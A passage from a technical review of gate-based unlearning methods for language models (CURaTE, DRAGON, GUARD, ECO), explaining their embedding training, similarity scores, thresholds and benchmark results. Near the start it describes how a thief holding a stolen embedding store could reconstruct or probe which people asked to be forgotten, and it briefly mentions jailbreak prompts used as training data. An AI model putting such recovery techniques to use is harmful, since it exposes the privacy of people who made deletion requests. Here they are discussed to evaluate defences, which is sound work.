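The rates are lower than in 2023 partly because this attack used at most five rounds and kept one guess at a time. In the right-hand column, a success means recovering the paraphrase. A thief who broke into DRAGON's store would also be trying to recover paraphrases, and one that names Hsiao Yun-Hwa and asks about her parents' jobs is nearly as revealing as the original. The rate for instructions about health was 47.4% with the OpenAI model. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped. Questions about people also follow stock patterns.

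According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known method of reconstructing text from vectors also requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Zero2Text, a recent method, needs no leaked texts or training, only the ability to send text to the model. An operator who trains a private embedding model is therefore better protected than one who uses a public API. But the gate needs the store and the model together, so someone who breaks into its server may get both.

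A thief with both could embed "What is the profession of X's father?" for every X on a list of names and see which ones score unusually high, without reconstructing anything. The gate performs the same calculation on every prompt, so any store that works for the gate can also be used for this attack.

Operators can still make full reconstruction harder. Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to each vector, which cut their reconstruction score (a measure of overlap with the true text) to 13% of its former value and reduced search quality by only 2%. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) has since proposed an attack that first trains a model to remove such noise. Storing each entry of the vector in 8 bits also helps, but apparently less with questions, the kind of text an unlearning store most needs to protect. Seputis and colleagues found that it reduced the reconstruction score from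 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on Quora questions.

Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they encode. That seems right for a list of people who asked to be forgotten.

### CURaTE's training

The gate in CURaTE embeds each request as it arrives, without rewording it, and relies on an embedding model trained to treat rewordings as similar and near misses as different. Bae and colleagues start from a public model with about 109 million parameters and train it before any requests come in.

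1. They take 6,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.
2. A language model rewrites each question so that the answer stays the same. The question and its paraphrase form a positive pair.
3. The language model also writes a question that looks like the original but has a different answer, by changing the subject, the object or the relation between them. The original and this look-alike form the first kind of hard negative.
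4. It then writes a look-alike of the paraphrase, which gives the second kind of hard negative.

In an invented example, the original is "Who wrote *Emma*?", the paraphrase is "Which author wrote *Emma*?", and the two look-alikes are "Who wrote *Ivanhoe*?" and "Which composer scored *Emma*?" The full set has 18,000 pairs. Some of the generated sentences are statements, since users don't always phrase a request as a question.

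Training then adjusts the model to reduce the contrastive loss:

L = (1 ÷ 2N) × sum over pairs of [ y d² + (1 − y) max(0, m − d)² ]

N is the number of pairs in the batch, and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts. The label y is 1 for a positive pair and 0 for a negative one. The margin m is 0.5.

For a positive pair, only the first term counts, and it shrinks as the cosine approaches 1. For a negative pair, only the second term counts, and it is zero when the cosine is 0.5 or lower. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.8 contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum. A look-alike with a cosine of 0.9 contributes (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16, so pushing it away can reduce the sum by more than pulling the paraphrase closer.

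The model makes one pass over the pairs, and then its training is finished. It never sees a forget set or a retain set.

### What the hard negatives contribute

Bae and colleagues compared several versions of the training on the benchmarks TOFU, RETURN, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ScienceQA (school science questions).

| Training of the embedding model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
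| None | 0.783 | 0.939 |
| 18,000 pairs, random negatives | 0.581 | 0.998 |
| 12,000 pairs, one kind of hard negative | 0.859 | 0.958 |
| 12,000 pairs, both kinds of hard negative | 0.899 | 0.937 |
| 18,000 pairs, both kinds of hard negative | 0.901 | 0.931 |

Training with random negatives was worse than no training. The model caught nearly every in-scope prompt, but 42 of every 100 refusals were mistakes. The loss function may explain this. Two questions picked at random usually have a low cosine similarity already, so the negative pairs contribute nothing to the loss and the model learns only from the positive pairs. It learns to pull similar texts together, but not to separate similar texts that ask for different things.

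Training on hard negatives cut wrong refusals from 22 per 100 to 10, compared with the untrained model. Recall didn't improve, so fewer wrong refusals were the only benefit. Including the second kind of hard negative raised precision by four points with the same number of pairs, while adding another 6,000 pairs changed very little.

If every version in the table used the same threshold, part of the gap could come from training that shifted all the scores up or down, which a different threshold would correct. The gain also depends on the starting model. With bge-base, another public model, the full training raised precision only from 0.774 to 0.808.

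### Speed, and what happens as the store grows

On RETURN, CURaTE took 0.04 seconds to register a round of requests made up of ten questions about each of three people, or little more than a millisecond per question. Checking a prompt added 10 milliseconds, compared with roughly 5 milliseconds per TOFU prompt for DRAGON's detector.

Comparing a prompt with every stored vector takes longer as requests accumulate. Bae and colleagues timed searches of larger stores using FAISS, a vector search library. With 200,000 entries, a search took about 5 milliseconds. With 1 million, an exact search took 623 milliseconds, and an approximate search, which skips most of the store, took 115. Five times as many entries shouldn't make the same kind of search a hundred times slower, so the 5-millisecond figure probably comes from a faster method. Users would hardly notice any of these delays, because the language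 model usually takes longer to write its answer.

Approximate search can miss a stored vector that is close to the prompt's. Its Recall@10 was about 0.79, meaning it found about 79% of the ten nearest vectors on average. The gate needs only one vector above the threshold, so a person with several stored questions on the same subject has some protection against a miss. If only one stored question resembles the prompt and the search misses it, the gate lets the prompt through.

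False alarms may be the bigger problem at this scale. Suppose each stored vector had a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given harmless prompt, independently of the others. The chance of at least one match would be 18% with 200,000 vectors and 63% with a million. Real stored questions resemble one another, so the true figures would probably be lower, but they can only rise as the store grows. The largest store on which Bae and colleagues measured accuracy contained about 2,400 questions, and they acknowledge that thousands or millions of requests would need further experiments.

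Reducing each vector to 32 entries of 8 bits made the store about 20 times smaller, but lowered precision from 0.901 to 0.880 and recall from 0.931 to 0.923. The smaller vectors may also make the text harder to recover, though nobody seems to have tested that on an unlearning store.

### The same question about a different person

In the toy example, the question about Jane Austen's father scored 0.86 because the entry for the person was small. If that entry is 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1, the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father scores 0.98 and the one about Jane Austen's father scores 0.27. Both versions of the vectors record who the question is about, but the larger entry gives the person more weight in the score.

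A rare name tends to have little effect on a sentence embedding. The model compresses the whole sentence into one vector, and most of the words in "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" belong to a template that could be used for anyone. The model also learns to represent a name from the texts that mention it. "Jane Austen" appears many times in its training data, but the model will probably split "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" into fragments that carry little meaning. Finally, the pairs used to train embedding models mostly reward matching topics, and the right answer seldom depends on a single unfamiliar name.

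Research on search engines supports this. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared embedding-based search with keyword search on plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Embedding-based search was far worse at finding passages that answered them. It handled questions about well-known people and places, but it handled obscure ones only if it had been trained on the same question pattern. Adding more training data did not solve the problem.

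*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports that DPR, an embedding-based system, put a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 56.6% of these questions, while BM25, a standard keyword formula, did so for 70.8%. BM25 gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents, so a rare name like Furset dominates the search. Combining the two systems raised the figure to 73.3%, which is some evidence for gates that check names as well as embeddings.

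These experiments matched questions with passages, whereas a gate matches questions with other questions. Embedding models have also improved since 2021. But *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) still lists less common entities as a known weakness and cites work in which outside knowledge about them helped.

DRAGON's results on TOFU measure the confusion more directly. For the 400-question request, the table gives the share of questions about other authors that the detector wrongly flagged.

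| Threshold | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00% |
| 0.8 | 0.53% |
| 0.7 | 2.81% |
| 0.6 | 24.69% |

DRAGON adds 1 to the score if the prompt contains a forgotten name or if a trained classifier flags it. Either would have put a question's score above 0.9, and none of these questions scored that high, so the false alarms at lower thresholds must come from cosine similarity alone. About a quarter of the questions about authors who had not asked to be forgotten had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with at least one stored question.

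### Is one vector enough?

A more basic explanation would be that one vector can't hold enough information. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of entries in a vector limits which sets of documents a search can return as its top results. For any fixed number of entries, there are sets that no query vector can pick out (*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026). Weller and colleagues built a dataset of very simple queries around this limit, and even the best embedding models failed on it.

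Giving each text several vectors helps. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is an exponential gap between using one vector and using several to rank documents. On its own benchmark, further training barely improved the single-vector models.

This probably doesn't explain the failure with Jane Austen's father, though, because a gate only has to notice one close neighbour, whereas a search engine may have to return any combination of documents. A single vector could do the gate's job if half of it described the person and the other half the question. Two texts that shared both would have a cosine of 1, and two that shared only one would have a cosine of about 0.5. It is difficult to get a model to learn this balance, and CURaTE's hard negatives are meant to teach it. A single vector is more clearly a problem when the prompt is long, because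 one question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father at the end of a page of harmless text has little effect on the vector for the whole page.

### What CURaTE's tests cover

On TOFU, Bae and colleagues registered requests in three stages, covering 10, 15 and then 20 authors. They tested the forget set with reworded questions because the exact questions were in the store and would have been trivial to catch. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer.

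| Questions | No unlearning, last stage | CURaTE, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors, reworded | 0.509 | 0.043 |
| Other invented authors | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Look-alike questions | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| Real authors | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| World facts | 0.913 | 0.913 |

The 400 questions about other invented authors are the real test of template confusion, because almost all of them name someone and many ask about the same things as the stored questions, such as a parent's profession. The score on these questions fell by 0.012. If a wrongly refused question scores close to zero, the gate refused about 5 of the 400. That is a good result. The work on search engines would suggest a worse one, since the embedding model can't have learned anything about invented authors from Google searches.

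The test still uses names that any model should be able to tell apart easily, such as those of TOFU's fictional writers Phuong Tran, Getachew Fikru and Matej Kovařík. The results don't show what would happen to a question about another writer called Hsiao, or about one whose name differs from a forgotten name by a single syllable. If two people had exactly the same name, identically worded questions about them would have identical vectors.

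The look-alike questions don't fill this gap because the ones for TOFU and RETURN contain no proper names. One forgotten question in RETURN is "How many films did Ingmar Bergman direct?", and the example of a look-alike is "How many colors are in a standard rainbow?" They share little beyond "How many", so an embedding model can easily separate them. The nearly unchanged score of 0.597 is therefore very little evidence about confusion between people. A harder test would keep the question and change only the director.

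Results on TruthfulQA give some idea of how the gate would handle closer look-alikes. GPT-4o was free to use proper names when writing look-alikes for this dataset. For example, it turned "What are some EU countries with big reserves of oil?" into "What are some EU countries known for their large wine production?" On questions like this, CURaTE scored 0.593 in the last stage, compared with 0.701 without unlearning. If refusals again score near zero, the gate wrongly refused about 15% of these questions, with the same threshold as on TOFU.

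RETURN tests the opposite confusion, between different questions about the same person. The gate correctly refused the question about the number of Bergman's films and answered one about Bergman's cinematographers. Scores from a run with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, allow a rough estimate of how often the gate refused harmless questions about the 30 people who made requests. The final score on these questions fell from 0.614 to 0.575 in one half of the set and from 0.577 to 0.560 in the other, which suggests that the gate refused between 3% and 7% of them, whereas a name filter would have refused them all. The score didn't change on the 600 questions about people who had made no request.

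Those 600 questions name real people and include common patterns such as "When was Meghan Trainor born?", so they cover some of what the look-alikes leave out. But nobody wrote them to match a particular stored question. CURaTE also used a stricter threshold on RETURN, 0.9 instead of 0.8, which would have helped reduce false alarms.

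## Word overlap and combined scores

A sentence embedding can fail to capture a rare name in a question because it combines the name with all the other words. Measures of word overlap keep the words separate, so they may be useful as a second check. DRAGON uses two of them, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, in its gate for hazardous subjects. Researchers designed both to grade machine-written text against a human reference, and both work poorly as gate scores for questions that share a template.

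### ROUGE-L

Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed ROUGE-L in 2004 for grading automatic summaries. It looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. This series is the longest common subsequence, and LCS is its length in words. If the stored question has m words and the prompt has n, then:

R = LCS ÷ m

P = LCS ÷ n

F = (1 + β²) R P ÷ (R + β² P)

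Lin calls R recall and P precision, but here they measure the overlap between two texts, not a gate's error rates. β sets how heavily R is weighted relative to P. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to F = 2 LCS ÷ (m + n).

A program finds the LCS by filling in a table much like the one for edit distance. If word i of one text equals word j of the other, the entry L(i, j) is L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise it is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

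Suppose the store contains "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?", which has eight words if "Yun-Hwa's" counts as one.

| Prompt | Longest shared series | P | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did Hsiao Yun-Hwa's dad earn a living? | Hsiao Yun-Hwa's | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0.25 |
| What is the profession of Matej Kovařík's father? | what is the profession of … father | 6/8 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father: what is his profession? | Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father | 3/7 | 3/8 | 0.40 |

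The first prompt asks for the forgotten fact and scores 0.25. The second asks about a different author and scores 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the first also catches the second. Software that splits words at hyphens and apostrophes would give 0.40 and 0.74, which narrows the gap but does not change the order. The second prompt scores higher because ROUGE-L gives "the" as much weight as "Hsiao", and the template supplies six of the eight words.

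The third prompt loses points for word order. It shares both "what is … profession" and "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father" with the stored question, but in the opposite order, so ROUGE-L counts only one of them. Lin illustrates this weakness with the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L gives both "the gunman police killed" and "the gunman kill police" a score of 0.5.

Long prompts are a problem for ROUGE-L as well as embeddings. If a 300-word prompt ends with the exact stored question, R is 1 but F is only 16 ÷ 308 = 0.05. Lin's package could avoid this, because it used such a large β for the summarisation contests that only R mattered. But a gate that used R alone would give high scores to long harmless texts, since almost any page of English contains "is", "the" and "of" in that order. DRAGON's formula doesn't specify which version of ROUGE-L it uses.

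ROUGE-L is better at catching copied text, such as a prompt that pastes in a paragraph from a Harry Potter book and asks the model to continue. Measuring word overlap always requires stored text to compare against, so the operator would have to keep a copy of the book. This may be why DRAGON doesn't use word overlap for private records, which it stores only as embeddings. For hazardous subjects, it stores the paraphrased questions as text.

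### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact word matches with degrees of similarity. DRAGON also uses this measure to choose the paraphrases for its store. It combines the cosine similarities between the context-dependent vectors of the two texts' tokens:

R = average, over tokens in the stored question, of the highest cosine with any token in the prompt

P = average, over tokens in the prompt, of the highest cosine with any token in the stored question

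F = 2 P R ÷ (P + R)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older metrics for grading translations, give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is closer in meaning. ROUGE-L does the same, with scores of 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. BERTScore can give credit for near-synonyms such as "foreign" and "imported", so it should also do better on "dad" and "father".

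It is less likely to help with the Kovařík question, because six of the eight words have exact copies in the stored question and the other two are names in the same position, which probably have fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues offer an option to give rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a name that appears in few sentences counts for more than "the".

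In a gate, this option could give a forgotten name zero weight. If the store holds only 20 questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and the operator counts word frequencies in the store, her name appears in every reference sentence. Its weight is then −log 1 = 0. The operator would have to count frequencies in ordinary text instead.

### Why unrelated sentences score 0.83

BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that real scores stay within a much narrower range. They suggest that the geometry of the embeddings may be responsible. The matching rule also raises scores because it keeps only the best match for each token.

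To make the scores easier to read, they paired random sentences a million times for each language and model, and averaged the scores to get a baseline b. The rescaled score is:

(score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

After rescaling, a sentence pair that scores no better than random gets 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. The PyPI page *PyTorch implementation of BERT score* gives an example in which a raw F of 0.959 becomes 0.759. The example uses RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that computes vectors for text. Solving the formula for b gives about 0.83, which is the average raw score of two unrelated English sentences with this model.

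Rescaling doesn't change which of two texts scores higher, as Zhang and colleagues note, so it is optional if the scores are only used to rank translation systems. It matters much more for a gate, which compares the score with a fixed threshold and may add it to other scores first.

### A name match plus a cosine

In the November 2025 preprint on DRAGON, Wang and colleagues give this score for private records:

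score(x) = name(x) + max over i of cos(e(x), sᵢ)

Here name(x) is 1 if the prompt contains a forgotten person's name and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the largest cosine similarity between the prompt and the stored paraphrases. DRAGON treats the prompt as in scope if the score is greater than the threshold τ.

The largest cosine is almost always between 0 and 1, so a name match adds as much to the sum as the entire range of the cosine. In practice, the formula therefore reduces to one of two simple rules rather than weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other.

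- If τ is below 1, a name is enough to trigger the gate, because the score is then at least 1. Without a name, the cosine alone must exceed τ. The rule is "name present, or similarity above τ".
- If τ is at least 1 but below 2, a prompt without a name can never trigger the gate, because its score can't exceed 1. With a name, the cosine must exceed τ − 1. The rule is "name present, and similarity above τ − 1".

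The four kinds of prompt from the start show the difference. The cosines for the first and last rows come from the earlier toy vectors, and the other two are made up.

| Prompt | Cosine | Score | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father's profession | 0.97 | 1.97 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| The same question, naming only her book | 0.78 | 0.78 | Stop | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
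| Put three names, including hers, in order | 0.35 | 1.35 | Stop (wrong) | Stop (wrong) | Pass |
| Jane Austen's father's profession | 0.86 | 0.86 | Stop (wrong) | Pass | Pass |

No threshold classifies all four prompts correctly, because the question about Austen scores higher than the one that names only the book. Raising τ from 0.9 to 1.5 stops the gate from flagging the alphabetical list, but the gate would then also miss an unnamed question with a cosine of 0.99.

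Giving the name less weight would let the score trade off a name match against text similarity. If a name added 0.3 instead of 1 and τ were 0.9, a prompt with the name would need a cosine above 0.6, and one without it would need a cosine above 0.9. The gate would let the alphabetical list through and still catch questions that omit the name but closely resemble a stored one.

### Which rule DRAGON uses

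In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Wang and colleagues report tests on TOFU only at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, so the first rule applies. At these thresholds, DRAGON is a name filter with an embedding search for prompts that omit the name. Any one of its signals is enough to trigger the gate, although Wang and colleagues describe them as forming a "unified confidence score".

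This rule suits a request that covers everything about a person, but when the request covers only selected facts, it has the same flaw as a plain name filter. The second rule would work better there, but it would miss every question that doesn't name the person. An operator who handles both kinds of request would need a different threshold for each.

The published formula has a third term, which adds 1 if a trained classifier judges the prompt to be privacy-related. If the threshold is below 1, the classifier's vote is also enough by itself. This could be too broad, since a question can be privacy-related without being about anyone on the list. With a threshold between 1 and 2, the gate needs either both votes or one vote plus a cosine above τ − 1. It can then stop a question that contains no listed name and that the second rule would miss, if the classifier flags it.

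### Three terms for hazardous subjects

A request about hazardous knowledge gives the gate no name to search for. DRAGON's score for this case is:

score(x) = vote(x) + max over i of BERTScore(sᵢ, x) + ROUGE-L(store, x)

The vote is 1 if a classifier's probability that the prompt is harmful exceeds a separate threshold, τ₁, and 0 otherwise. The sᵢ are now stored questions instead of vectors. The formula has no "max" for ROUGE-L, but DRAGON presumably takes the highest score, which is Lin's rule for several references.

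The three terms use different scales. In the made-up example below, the last column replaces raw BERTScore with a version rescaled with a baseline of 0.83.

| Prompt | Vote | Raw BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Raw sum | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, flagged by the classifier | 1 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2.08 | 1.49 |
| Hazardous, missed by the classifier | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| Harmless, worded like a stored question | 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
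| Harmless and unrelated | 0 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

The harmless question in the third row has a higher raw sum than the hazardous one in the second, but a lower rescaled sum. Rescaling can't change the order of BERTScores by themselves, but it can change the order once another score is added to them.

Most raw BERTScores for English sentences fall between about 0.83 and 1, so replacing an unrelated sentence with an identical one raises the score by only about 0.17. The same change can raise ROUGE-L by up to 1, about six times as much. ROUGE-L therefore has more influence over close cases when the raw scores are added, even though it is worse at recognising paraphrases.

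The vote has the opposite problem, because it discards information. If τ₁ is 0.5, prompts with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both get a full point, while a prompt with 0.49 gets nothing. The small difference between 0.49 and 0.51 therefore changes the total by more than BERTScore normally can.

Prompts with a standard format can also inflate the overlap. Wang and colleagues print example prompts for two benchmarks, WMDP and MMLU, the latter a collection of exam questions on academic and professional subjects. Both prompts begin by introducing multiple-choice questions with answers about a subject, and the openings for biology and anatomy share nine of their ten words. If the gate's input includes these openings, the shared words raise the ROUGE-L score of a harmless anatomy question, regardless of how the question itself is worded.

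An operator could use logistic regression to learn from labelled prompts how much weight to give each score, instead of adding the raw scores. This requires examples of out-of-scope prompts. Wang and colleagues present DRAGON as not needing such examples, but their classifier for hazardous subjects already uses some, since it trains on ordinary MMLU questions as well as synthetic harmful ones.

### Thresholds that don't fit the formula

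For WMDP, Wang and colleagues report thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The unrelated prompt in the example has a raw sum of 0.98, above all of them. A real store would raise the sum further, because the formula takes the highest BERTScore over all stored questions. If DRAGON added raw scores from a model like RoBERTa-large, it would stop nearly every prompt at these thresholds.

The gate's false alarm rate on MMLU was below 1% throughout, so the thresholds can't apply to the raw sum as printed, at least with that BERTScore model. Rescaled scores would fit the results better, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Anyone who rebuilds the gate from the formula should measure typical scores before copying a threshold.

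The paper is also inconsistent about which model it uses as the classifier. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues name Llama-3.1-7B-Instruct in the main text and RoBERTa-base in the appendix. Meta released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, not 7 billion. In the published version, Wang and colleagues name no model in the main text but still name RoBERTa-base in the appendix, where they also give the scoring model's size as at most 1 billion parameters. RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million, is the more likely classifier.

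The choice affects how long the gate takes to run, although the classifier accounts for only part of that time. DRAGON's detector took about 238 milliseconds per WMDP question and about 5 per TOFU question. BERTScore and ROUGE-L have to compare the prompt with the stored texts token by token, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Accuracy on the forget data

Wang and colleagues compare DRAGON with two other detectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues' classifier, which also uses RoBERTa, checks prompts before they reach the model. Thaker and colleagues' filter uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to check whether a prompt falls under the request. The table gives the percentage of in-scope questions that each detector caught.

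| Test set | RoBERTa classifier | GPT-4o filter | DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| TOFU, 5% | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| TOFU, 10% | 100.0 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| WMDP biology | 84.2 | 93.1 | 98.9 |
| WMDP chemistry | 78.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 79.4 | 97.5 | 96.7 |

The perfect scores on TOFU are weak evidence that either detector would catch new questions about the same authors, because the RoBERTa classifier was trained on the same forget questions that appear in the test, and DRAGON's store contains paraphrases of them. DRAGON also benefits from its name match. The GPT-4o filter had only a list of names, and missed 2 of 40 questions, 5 of 200 and about 31 of 400.

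WMDP is a better test because the detectors didn't train on its questions. DRAGON did best on biology, but the GPT-4o filter did slightly better on the other two subjects. The filter's perfect score on chemistry may mean little. The filter has GPT-4o judge whether a question would be appropriate for "a general college biology or computer science exam" and counts a "no" as a detection, so it could easily flag a harmless chemistry question too.

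DRAGON's WMDP scores in this comparison match its results at a threshold of 0.5, the lowest threshold that Wang and colleagues report. At 0.9, it caught 96.6% of the biology questions, 94.9% of the chemistry questions and 92.1% of the cybersecurity questions. It still beat the RoBERTa classifier by a wide margin but fell further behind the GPT-4o filter on chemistry and cybersecurity.

If DRAGON's own classifier is RoBERTa-base, it is similar to the detector that DRAGON outperformed. Both were trained on 300 synthetic harmful questions, with MMLU questions as the harmless examples. The gain of 15 to 20 points on WMDP would then come mainly from the two similarity scores, a more lenient threshold, or both. The comparison can't show which, because it doesn't include false alarm rates for the other detectors.

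Accuracy on forget data is recall, so a gate that refuses every prompt scores 100%. Suppose one gate catches 99% of in-scope prompts with a false alarm rate of 5%, and another catches 84% with a rate of 0.1%. The first has higher accuracy on forget data, but lowering the second gate's threshold until its false alarm rate is also 5% might raise its recall above 99%.

A fair comparison would run every detector on the same out-of-scope prompts, including questions that share a name or a template with the forget set. The tester would adjust the thresholds until the false alarm rates matched, then compare recall. A detector that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the tester would have to measure its false alarm rate first and set the other detectors to match.

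## Trained classifiers and a second reading by a language model

In the toy example with three-entry vectors, the question about Jane Austen's father scored 0.86 against a stored question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents. Cosine similarity can't learn that the person matters more than the topic, but a trained classifier can. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and converts it to a probability:

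p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · z + b

Here z is the prompt's embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose training gives w = (0, 0, 4) and b = 0, so that only the entry for the person affects s. The question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father has the vector (4, 1, 1), so s = 4 and the probability is 0.98. The question about Jane Austen's father has the vector (4, 1, −1), so s = −4 and the probability is 0.02.

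A classifier needs training examples of both prompts that ask for forgotten content and prompts that don't. If the training data contained only questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a classifier that flagged every prompt would make no errors on it. The operator therefore has to collect and label a retain set of prompts the model should still answer. Each new forget request changes which prompts the classifier should flag, so the operator has to retrain it, and probably has to keep the questions from earlier requests as training data.

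### ECO's classifier

Liu and colleagues' 2024 system, ECO, uses a classifier to decide which prompts to corrupt with noise. For each unlearning task, they fine-tuned a small language model, either RoBERTa or a Llama model with about a billion parameters, to output the probability that a prompt is in scope. They chose the threshold on separate validation data, in some tests using a calibration method called conformal prediction.

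For the TOFU request that covers two authors, they trained the classifier on all 40 forget questions and all 3,960 others. It made no mistakes on these training questions. It flagged none of 217 questions about real authors and world facts, and none of 41,297 questions from general benchmarks. But, as in the DRAGON comparison, the test contained no new questions about the invented authors.

In a harder test using MMLU, Liu and colleagues built one classifier each for economics, law and physics, and checked whether it wrongly flagged questions from neighbouring subjects. The law classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 108 questions on jurisprudence, but none of 363 on business ethics, logical fallacies and US foreign policy. Each of the three classifiers missed fewer than 2% of the questions it should have flagged.

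Thaker and colleagues found that the first WMDP classifiers relied on a line at the start of each training question that named its subject, instead of on the question itself. People who use a live service don't announce the subject first, so this shortcut would have been useless there. Liu and colleagues then removed the line, added 3,000 synthetic questions and trained a new classifier. The shortcut may partly explain why Liu and colleagues report missing 0.9% of WMDP questions with a classifier trained on synthetic data, while the RoBERTa classifier in the DRAGON comparison missed between 16% and 22%.

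A classifier can also fail when the format changes. Thaker and colleagues trained one on the scientific articles that accompany WMDP, and it did no better than chance on WMDP's exam questions. It worked only after they trained it on half of those questions.

Gaps in the training data also matter, though it is hard to say how much. Liu and colleagues trained one classifier on 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and only 2 chemistry questions, and it missed about 27% of the forget questions in the test. They blame the shortage of chemistry examples, but chemistry makes up only about 11% of WMDP, so chemistry questions can't account for all the misses unless the 27% is an average that gives each subject equal weight.

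### GUARD's classifier

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains much less of the classifier, only a small neural network with one hidden layer. The system runs the prompt through a language model whose weights stay fixed, averages the token vectors from its second-to-last layer, and passes the result to the small network. When Bae and colleagues timed GUARD on RETURN, it took 2.8 seconds to process a round of requests.

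Labelled data is the larger burden. For the two-author TOFU request, Deng and colleagues used a language model to expand the 40 forget questions into 880 training prompts, including rewordings, attempted jailbreaks and versions padded with irrelevant text. They trained the classifier on these and 86,449 out-of-scope prompts. To stop the larger group from dominating, they weighted each group by the inverse of its frequency, so an error on an in-scope prompt counted about 98 times as much as an error on an out-of-scope one.

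The resulting classifier missed 2.6% of reworded forget questions and flagged 0.02% of reworded questions about other authors. For the request covering 20 authors, the rates were 1.0% and 0.11%. The training data included other versions of the test questions, which made the tests easier than ones on facts absent from that data.

Bae and colleagues got much worse results from GUARD's classifier on RETURN, TOFU and ScienceQA.

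| Gate | Precision, first stage | Recall, first stage | Precision, last stage | Recall, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| CURaTE | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

GUARD caught slightly more of the in-scope prompts, but almost three in four of the prompts it flagged at the first stage were out of scope. Its false alarm rate may still have been moderate, because precision also depends on the share of prompts that are in scope. In a test with 30 in-scope questions and 1,000 others, GUARD's first-stage figures would mean about 76 false alarms, or just under 8% of the out-of-scope questions, while CURaTE's would mean about two.

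Bae and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, CURaTE. Their results may differ from those of Deng and colleagues partly because the classifier had less training data. On RETURN, Bae and colleagues made only 150 retain-set questions available for training, a tiny fraction of what Deng and colleagues used on TOFU. If so, the low precision reflects how much labelled data the classifier needs more than a flaw in its design, and an operator who can't collect enough data would have the same problem.

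### Blocking phrases instead of whole answers

GUARD's answers suffered less than you would expect from its classifier's precision, because GUARD doesn't refuse to answer when the classifier flags a prompt by mistake.

1. It embeds the prompt and finds the most similar answer in the forget set.
2. It extracts the key phrases from that answer, such as "civil engineer".
3. While the language model writes, GUARD keeps several candidate continuations and discards any that use one of those phrases. It also discards a continuation if the latest word is too similar in meaning to a forbidden phrase.

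Suppose the classifier wrongly flags the question about Jane Austen's father, and GUARD retrieves the forbidden answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The model can't write "civil engineer", but it can still correctly answer "clergyman", whereas CURaTE would have refused to answer. GUARD would make the response worse only if the correct answer resembled the forbidden one, for instance because another author's father was also an engineer.

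Bae and colleagues did find some damage. On TOFU's other invented authors, the overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.973 without unlearning to 0.775 with GUARD in the last stage, compared with 0.961 for CURaTE. GUARD was also slow, adding 25.5 seconds to each prompt on RETURN, mainly because it had to compare many possible continuations.

Blocking phrases also makes the store more sensitive, because GUARD needs the forgotten answers, or at least their key phrases, while DRAGON and CURaTE can work with questions alone. GUARD also has to retrieve the right answer. For reworded TOFU questions, Deng and colleagues measured a retrieval accuracy of 95% with 2 forgotten authors and 91% with 20. Re-ranking the top five candidates with a second model raised these figures to 97% and 96%. When retrieval fails, GUARD blocks the wrong phrases, and the model may reveal the forgotten fact even though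 the classifier classified the prompt correctly.

### Asking a language model directly

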